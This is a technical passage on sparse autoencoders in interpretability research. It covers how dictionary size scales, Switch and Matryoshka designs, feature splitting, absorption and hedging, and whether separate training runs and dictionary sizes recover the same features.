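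The number of training tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents. With 128 times as many latents and 23 times as many tokens, the average latent gets less than a fifth as many training examples. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes GPU code that reduces the compute per token by skipping inactive latents. This speeds up every major step except the encoder's first pass, which has to compute all the scores to determine which latents to keep. In theory, the code reduces compute by a factor approaching six. The 16-million-latent dictionary was still so large that training it required splitting it into 512 parts.

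With $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The resources needed to train equally accurate dictionaries for successive generations of models therefore grow faster than the models do.

Data may matter less than the convergence results suggest, at least for common benchmark scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK dictionaries with about 64,000 latents, trained on Qwen3-8B. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens recovered 98.4% of the loss and had an automated interpretability score of 0.852, compared with 98.9% and 0.866 for one trained on 500 million. The dictionary trained on less data did slightly better on a test of whether single latents match known properties. These results don't show that 5 million tokens are enough, because loss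 recovered is an insensitive measure and, as the paper warns, good scores don't guarantee that training will find the same latents again. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates the number of different activation vectors from the number of times training repeats them, which a token count usually combines.

### Switch autoencoders

One way to avoid scoring every latent is to divide the dictionary into parts and use one part at a time. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a small network called a router. For each activation vector, the router assigns a probability to each of several small top-k autoencoders, called experts. The most probable expert $i^*$ encodes and decodes the vector, and the others do nothing:

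$$\hat x = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $E_{i^*}$ is the expert's reconstruction and $p_{i^*}(x)$ is its probability. Multiplying by the probability gives the router a gradient. An extra loss term encourages the router to send equal numbers of vectors to all experts, because otherwise a few could receive most of them.

Dividing 24,576 latents among 128 experts gives each expert 192 and reduces the computation per vector by a factor of about 128. On GPT-2 small with $k = 32$, Switch autoencoders often reached the same error as ordinary top-k autoencoders with about a tenth of the training compute. A larger Switch autoencoder, with eight experts of 24,576 latents each, needs about as much computation per vector as a single top-k autoencoder with 24,576 latents, and it reconstructs better.

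But Switch autoencoders reconstruct worse than top-k autoencoders with the same dictionary size. If the router sends legal text to one expert and sports reports to another, each expert may need its own latent for the past tense. Mudide and colleagues looked for such copies by counting decoder directions that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another direction. They found none in top-k dictionaries, but 5% to 10% of the directions in Switch dictionaries met this threshold. The gap in reconstruction error narrowed as dictionaries grew, so it may matter less at large sizes, where saving compute is most useful. Switch autoencoders also worked less well on the outputs of MLP and attention blocks than on the residual stream.

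### Dictionary sizes since 2024

The largest dictionaries in the main open releases of 2025 and 2026 have about a million latents, far fewer than the GPT-4 dictionary, which is now mainly of historical interest. They are part of Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The million-latent versions cover the residual stream at four layers of each model. The original Gemma Scope already included dictionaries of that size in 2024, so the maximum size has hardly changed.

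*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a smaller dictionary, with 262,000 latents, for most purposes. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, is the large top-k collection. Its dictionaries have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents, use a $k$ of 50 or 100, and cover every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two open autoencoders for a larger network, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

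The scaling law gives one plausible reason why open dictionaries stopped growing. In the GPT-4 figures, increasing the number of latents from one million to 16 million with $k = 32$ lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.30 but takes nearly 100 times as much compute. Developers who want to cover every layer of several models can probably make better use of that compute elsewhere.

### Lower error without better understanding

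It is also unclear how useful a lower error is. The infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$, mentioned at the start, is the clearest case of low error without understanding. Each of its latents only labels a single direction, so there is no shared property to name. Gao and colleagues note that, with their way of setting the initial weights, an infinitely large top-k autoencoder would be optimal even before training.

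The same thing happens on a small scale with points spread evenly around a circle of radius one, if the latents are evenly spaced too and $k = 1$. Four latents give an average squared error of 0.18, eight give 0.05, and sixteen give 0.013. The error falls quickly because the extra latents divide the circle into shorter arcs, even though there is nothing to discover, since no point on the circle differs from any other.

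Comparing the errors of dictionaries of different sizes requires accounting for more than $k$, because the choice of active latents also carries information. Choosing 32 latents out of 131,072 can convey at most about 426 bits, while choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey at most about 650. The longer description should improve reconstruction somewhat, whether or not the new latents match features of the network.

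*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when a larger dictionary could spend its extra latents on features it already covers rather than on new ones. It treats training as a decision about where to put each additional latent. If every feature is a single direction, the best choice is always the most common feature that has no latent yet, so a larger dictionary finds more features. But some features may be curved shapes, such as a circle, which can absorb many latents. Suppose such a feature is present on 10% of inputs, and one more latent would reduce the error on those inputs by 0.01. That latent would lower the average error by 0.001. A latent for an undiscovered feature that occurs on one input in 10,000, and removes an error of 1 on that input, would lower the average by only 0.0001. Training would therefore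 divide up the common feature more finely and leave the rare one out.

In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The error follows a power law whether new latents find new features or subdivide old ones, so it's impossible to tell from a smooth scaling curve which is happening. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way. In their experiments on artificial surfaces, the problem went away when points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they may in real networks.

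Some evidence suggests that larger dictionaries are better in ways that reconstruction error doesn't measure. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that increasing $n$ generally improved probe loss, ablation sparsity and descriptions by token pattern. But probe loss is biased towards large dictionaries, because it uses the best latent for each task and a larger dictionary offers more candidates. For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed better and had about the same automated interpretability scores. But size did not solve the problem of mixed latents. Even after training the 16-million-latent dictionary, Gao and colleagues judged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning.

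A larger dictionary is sometimes worse even at reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B. For the outputs of attention blocks, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers at the same target L0. At the third layer, they also explained relatively little of the variance at L0 values of both 80 and 160. The researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into narrower, less consistent pieces.

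## How concepts split and absorb one another

Adding latents to a dictionary can change what the existing ones detect. Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a broad latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Later work found two subtler effects, absorption and hedging, which can leave a latent with a sensible name that doesn't quite match what it detects.

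### One example of each effect

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as one feature and the word "short" as another. "Short" starts with S, so the second feature never occurs without the first. Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child.

| Effect | What the dictionary contains | What happens on the word "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | "Starts with capital S" and "starts with lowercase s", but no latent for the letter in general | The lowercase latent fires |
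| Feature absorption | "Starts with S" and "short" | Only "short" fires, and its decoder direction also supplies "starts with S" |
| Feature hedging | "Starts with S", with no room for "short" | "Starts with S" fires, but its direction includes some of "short" |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting and absorption using the set of inputs on which a latent fires. Splitting replaces a set $T$ with smaller sets $T_1, \dots, T_r$ that together cover it and barely overlap. Absorption means the parent latent's set leaves out some of the child's inputs. These sets don't reveal hedging, because a latent can fire on exactly the right inputs and still add the wrong direction.

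### Why a limit on active latents leads to absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave absorption its name and proved that training for sparsity rewards it. Let $f_1$ ("starts with S") and $f_2$ ("short") be perpendicular directions of length one, each with a strength of 1 when present. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The two latents have these encoder directions $e_i$ and decoder directions $d_i$:

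$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 .$$

For a word like "sun", the input is $f_1$, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is perfect. For "short", the input is $f_1 + f_2$ and the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is also perfect. Absorption therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but it lowers the sum of the activations on "short" from 2 to $2 - \delta$, so an L1 penalty is smallest at $\delta = 1$.

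A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty, but its limit of $k$ active latents has the same effect. Suppose $k = 2$ and the word "short" appears in a headline. Headlines have their own latent and their own perpendicular feature, which has a strength of 0.8 here.

| $\delta$ | Scores of "starts with S", "short" and "headline" | Latents kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0.8 | "Starts with S", "short" | 0.64 |
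| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.8 | "Short", "headline" | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0.8 | "Short", "headline" | 0 |

With separate latents for the letter and the word, the word takes up both slots and the reconstruction misses the headline. Full absorption lets one latent reconstruct both, which frees a slot for the headline. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for top-k in general, since absorption reduces the number of latents needed from two to one.

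The general latent now fires on words that start with S, except "short". Such exceptions depend on which words have their own latents, so a person who knows only the general latent's name can't tell which words it misses.

One latent can perfectly replace two only if the child concept never occurs without the parent and their strengths keep a fixed ratio. Chanin and colleagues relaxed both conditions in small artificial datasets, using autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. When the parent's strength varied a little, the parent latent still fired alongside the child, but typically at about 0.2 instead of 1, and it switched off when the parent was weak. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67. Absorption in real networks is therefore likely to be partial in many cases.

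Absorption also appeared clearly in a BatchTopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ and 12 artificial features. The features occurred often enough that, without absorption, the autoencoder would have needed an average of 2.14 active latents per input, slightly more than the limit of 2. Absorption reduces this to 1.90. A larger $k$ should weaken the incentive for absorption, and measurements on language models support this.

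### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using first letters, because the right answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new word, and compared the probes with latents from the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

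The "short" example comes from layer 3 in one of these dictionaries. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

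Removing latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent did. Once Chanin and colleagues had taken the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer had much effect. So the model was using the absorbed part of the latent to spell.

They turned this into a measure of how often absorption happens:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another whenever it raises a classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of cases detected.)
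2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. Estimate how much removing each active latent would harm the model's answer. Count a word as absorbed if one latent's effect is far larger than any other's and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

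The cosine test is easy to pass. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, about one random direction in nine has a cosine above 0.025, so the outcome depends mostly on the removal test.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some top-k dictionaries trained on Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

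These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it gives its answer.

*SAEBench* uses a broader version of the absorption metric that counts partial absorption and works at every layer. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption increased for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. All sizes had the same amount of training data, so some of the increase may come from larger dictionaries being less fully trained.

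### Hedging in small dictionaries

A dictionary with no latent for "short" can't absorb "starts with S" into that latent. But in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found a different problem in small dictionaries. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent tends to include part of the other feature.

Suppose "starts with S" ($f_1$) occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with "short" ($f_2$) on 10%, which is far more often than in real text. The dictionary has one latent, which uses the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If that direction is $f_1$, the reconstruction misses $f_2$ on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. The direction $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$ lowers the average to 0.07 because it reconstructs "short" much better and other S words only slightly worse.

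Reconstruction error therefore causes hedging, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this example, since the latent fires on the same inputs either way. Hedging also requires only that concepts be correlated, positively or negatively, not that one be the parent of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the mixing caused by a low L0 as another form of hedging.

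To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents' decoder directions contained pieces of features that the new latents covered, they should lose those pieces. Absorption would instead change the parent's encoder direction. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested. L0 had a much smaller effect than dictionary size.

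In one case, researchers added a single latent to a sparse autoencoder, and it detected stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent whose direction lost the largest component along the new latent's direction detected "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to stylesheets.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

A small dictionary hedges and a large one absorbs, so changing the size exchanges one fault for the other. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train several sizes at once, nested like Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 must also reconstruct the input on their own:

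$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat x_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Here $M$ contains the five dictionary sizes, $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the last term revives dead latents. BatchTopK selects the active latents once for the whole dictionary. Each smaller dictionary then uses the active latents within its range.

In the headline example, suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048, while the "short" and "headline" latents are in the last group. If "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", the four smaller dictionaries cannot represent its first letter.

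| | Error of each smaller dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Sum over all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1.64 | 0.64 | 7.20 |
| Full absorption | 2.64 | 0 | 10.56 |

Ordinary training looks only at the full dictionary and prefers absorption. Matryoshka training uses the sum and prefers separate latents.

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but its latent for female words still fired on them.

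On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka with BatchTopK at 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rates come from the *SAEBench* measure, which also counts partial absorption, so a rate of 0.49 doesn't mean that the main BatchTopK latents fail to activate on half the words. The difference in absorption is still very large compared with the loss of two percentage points of explained variance. At higher L0, the two designs also had similar downstream loss.

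Matryoshka also beat BatchTopK at every L0 on 35 tasks that probed the best single latent for a known property. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka's nested dictionaries with separate BatchTopK dictionaries of the same sizes, from 2,304 to 36,864 latents. Reconstruction improved with size for both designs, but BatchTopK explained more variance throughout. The gap in downstream loss narrowed as size increased. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train.

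These results come mostly from one language model, and the absorption results depend on first-letter tests. *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka's advantage in removing an unwanted concept did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The smaller model may represent the tested concepts too weakly for the test to work.

Matryoshka training makes hedging worse because it trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Hedging adds some of "short" to the encoder direction of "starts with S", while absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. When they weighted each size at 0.75 times the next larger one, probing and splitting scores were better than with equal weights or ordinary training, and absorption stayed fairly low. They don't expect one set of weights to balance hedging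 and absorption for every feature.

Jin and colleagues try to avoid the loss in reconstruction by keeping a single dictionary and penalising latents that have similar decoder directions. The penalty is larger when the latents are more active across a batch. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced absorption compared with BatchTopK without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka reduced absorption further, but it was the only design in the comparison that lost reconstruction quality. The penalty also reduced absorption in plain top-k autoencoders.

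### Finer detail or unreliable names

Splitting can add useful detail. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. They don't think this is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and the distinction is sometimes what a researcher wants.

Jin and colleagues see splitting as a fault because it hides the general concept that the model may use, and because latents that could have represented new concepts represent variations of known ones instead. If a latent for punctuation splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, no single latent represents punctuation. The loss of that latent matters only if the model uses the general concept. There is some evidence that it does for first letters, since the model relied on the "starts with S" part of the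 "short" latent.

The two views imply different results when someone searches for one concept. If splitting only adds detail, the search should find a few latents that together cover the concept, and a classifier using them should do about as well as a probe trained directly on the activation vectors. With a larger dictionary, covering the concept would just take more latents. If the general latent has gaps, the best-matching latent will still look right in its strongest examples, because those examples only show where it fires. The cases it misses will be spread over many narrow latents, so adding the next few will help little.

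Latents for a word's first letter show both splitting and absorption. Using the lowercase and capital L latents together raised the F1 score by about 0.08, as expected from harmless splitting, but each additional latent added less than 0.01. The best single latents did not match the probes in any of the Gemma Scope dictionaries. First letters may be an unusually bad case, since almost any common word can have its own latent and become an exception to the first-letter latent. A concept with only a few common subtypes might be easier to recover.

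In dictionaries with a low L0, first-letter latents had high precision but low recall, so it is much safer to trust one when it fires than when it is silent. At high L0 the pattern reversed. Low recall is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to check that a model is *not* doing something, such as deceiving its user. A labelled set of examples would reveal the cases a latent misses, but anyone who has one can also train a probe, and probes detected first letters better than the latents did.

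Absorption also makes it harder to remove a concept. Switching off the "starts with S" latent doesn't remove the letter information in the "short" latent. *SAEBench* found that for most designs, removing an unwanted concept worked less well in larger dictionaries, even when the test removed more latents. Splitting and absorption would each produce this result, so the test can't show which caused it.

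## Whether different dictionaries find the same concepts

Latents split, merge and develop gaps as a dictionary grows, so they may not correspond to anything fixed in the network. One view is that a network has a single set of basic features, and that good dictionaries get closer to it as they grow. Another is that a dictionary is one of many workable descriptions of the same activation vectors, so no size is more correct than another. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and others, argues for the second view. The paper defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains only units that can't be broken down further.

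### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching to test whether small dictionaries leave things out. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction error fell or rose.

Suppose the smaller dictionary has a latent for direction $d_1$ but none for $d_2$, which is perpendicular to it. On the input $d_1 + d_2$, the dictionary's squared error is 1. Adding a latent for $d_2$ removes that error, so this latent adds new information. If we instead add a second latent for $d_1$, the dictionary reconstructs an input of $d_1$ alone as $2d_1$, and the error rises from 0 to 1. The second latent can therefore be used only as a replacement for the first.

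Testing every combination this way would take too long, so they used a shortcut in GPT-2 small, counting a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were new compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. Where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information completely, in addition to describing some of it too coarsely.

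The larger dictionary's remaining latents overlap with latents in the smaller one, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups, adding them to the smaller dictionary and removing the latents they resembled. This usually lowered both the error and the number of active latents. But some of the larger dictionary's latents resembled several latents in the smaller one, which one would not expect if broad latents only split into narrower ones.

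Their explanation is that training for sparsity favours latents that represent combinations of concepts. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each colour and shape pair, needs only a single active latent. The nine latents add no information, but they give a sparser description.

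### Breaking latents into smaller ones

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to split them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-autoencoder, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

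Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also pointed in much the same directions as the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Latents in the large dictionary therefore look a lot like combinations of latents from a small one.

However, the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the other 45%, in which case the Einstein latent contains information that its meta-latents leave out. The meta-latent for a capital E also looks like a result of absorption, since a latent that has absorbed a first-letter feature will contain that feature's direction. That would be a fault of sparse training and wouldn't be evidence that the network lacks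 basic features.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They claim that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to reveal them, and they advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Their GPT-2 dictionaries used a sparsity penalty rather than top-k, and had an L0 of about 35 to 44 at every size.

### Training the same dictionary twice

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two top-k dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP block of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired latents one to one between the two dictionaries, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the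 same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of latents were shared between training runs. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, 30% were shared. Adding runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were easy to describe, including one for articles and other common words in legal text, so a single run misses concepts that another run would have found.

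Dictionaries agreed less as their size or $k$ increased, and more with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may overstate how well dictionaries agree.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small and counted how often each latent reappeared in other runs. A latent counted as reappearing if another run had a decoder direction whose cosine with its own was at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared about 75% of the time. The paper calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares designs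 with 16,384 latents each.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
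| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most stable but explain the least variance. JumpReLU explains as much variance as top-k with $k = 80$ but has a third as many unstable latents, so good reconstruction doesn't require instability.

Unstable latents also have less effect on the network. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did less damage to GPT-2's predictions. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

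The unstable latents are more reproducible as a group than individually. Their directions concentrate in a lower-dimensional region that is much the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues imitated this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Top-k dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any direction in a plane is a combination of two others, so many different sets of latents can describe the same plane. Runs on GPT-2 may similarly divide the same region in different ways, although the artificial example shows only that this could happen.

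Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report a consistency of 0.80 for top-k dictionaries trained on language-model activations. This is the average cosine after the best one-to-one pairing, so it can't be compared directly with 42% or 30%. For example, if five pairs have cosines of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.8, but only 60% of them pass a threshold of 0.7. The results may therefore conflict much less than they seem to.

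### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues make the most developed case for a single set of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ feature directions. They also require the directions to be distinct enough that two different combinations of up to $K$ features never produce the same vector. They call these features atoms.

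Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must then be worse in some way. It needs at least $K$ latents on some inputs, and at least $2K$ on some inputs if it has fewer than $M$ latents in total. With a million atoms and $K = 50$, a dictionary with even one fewer entry would need at least 100 latents on some input. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and the proof checker Lean has verified the results.

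Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct only approximately. The second main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. A dictionary with $n$ latents finds atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(n), \qquad T(n) = \sum_{j=n+1}^{M} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $M$. $T(n)$ is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $n$ most common, which is the tail that the dictionary has no room for. As the dictionary grows, this tail shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The result requires a suitable $k$, an error within a constant factor of the best possible, and atoms that sometimes occur without each other.

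Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why a small dictionary would contain atoms and not convenient mixtures. Imagine someone with a very limited vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save an entry and shorten the daily description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and the phrase "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They would then have as many entries as with "tree" and "sidewalk", and would need two words instead of one for the lone tree. The combined word is useful only if trees and sidewalks rarely appear separately, much as with the mixed latent for tennis and Wimbledon.

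The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of atom $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, then $T(n)$ is roughly proportional to $1/n$, and a dictionary with 4,096 latents is certain to find only the 64 most common atoms. Dictionaries did much better in simulations. The theorem gives a reason to expect that some latents will persist as dictionaries grow, but it doesn't predict how many.

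### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, each of which turns a whole text into one vector. They trained top-k dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings. They increased $k$ with dictionary size, from 32 to 128.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have a match in every larger one. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73% of decoder directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had such a match, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with a new seed.

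| Dictionary size | Latents matched in a second run of the same size | Latents matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

Paulo and Belrose found that a second run reproduces a smaller share of latents as dictionaries grow. The number reproduced still rises, from 470 to nearly 18,000. At size 32,768, moving to larger dictionaries loses only slightly more matches than changing the seed. Much of the apparent effect of size at that scale may therefore come from randomness in training.

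The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionaries' directions matched, compared with mostly 0% and never more than 15% of principal components.

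Principal components are a weak baseline because they have to be perpendicular and a modest change in the data can rotate many of them. A second run on the *same* data is a more informative comparison. It matched 87% of latents at size 4,096 and 54% at size 32,768, so the figure for 16,384 is probably in between. Compared with that figure, training on new data can remove more than half of the agreement, although a good deal remains.

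Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models with each other. They matched latents by when each one fires, because the two models' directions aren't comparable. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents had a counterpart whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more, including latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch.

### Parent concepts that vanish and return

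The theory's third prediction is that a large enough dictionary with a suitable $k$ should have one latent that fires for the parent concept and others for its children. This is the most surprising prediction, because general latents often develop gaps in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested it on the first letters of words, on cities with their countries and continents, and on the classification of living things. For each category, they picked the best single latent on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

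Some parent latents disappeared in the process. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Dictionary size | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, each of which also contains some of the "starts with a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent works again alongside the specific ones.

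Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that combine several atoms. For example, the parent concept "pet" might have two children, "cat" and "dog". If the dictionary has room for one latent, the best choice is a mixture that fires for every pet. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single latent fires for all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent. But an input about a cat then needs two active latents instead of one, so a separate latent for "pet" is possible only if $k$ is large enough.

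When Peng and colleagues trained the smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$ as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. The parent probably vanished because 32 active latents were too few, and it came back in the original series because $k$ rose with dictionary size. This fits the argument that a tight limit on active latents encourages absorption, and it could also explain why *SAEBench* found more absorption in larger dictionaries when L0 stayed within the same range.

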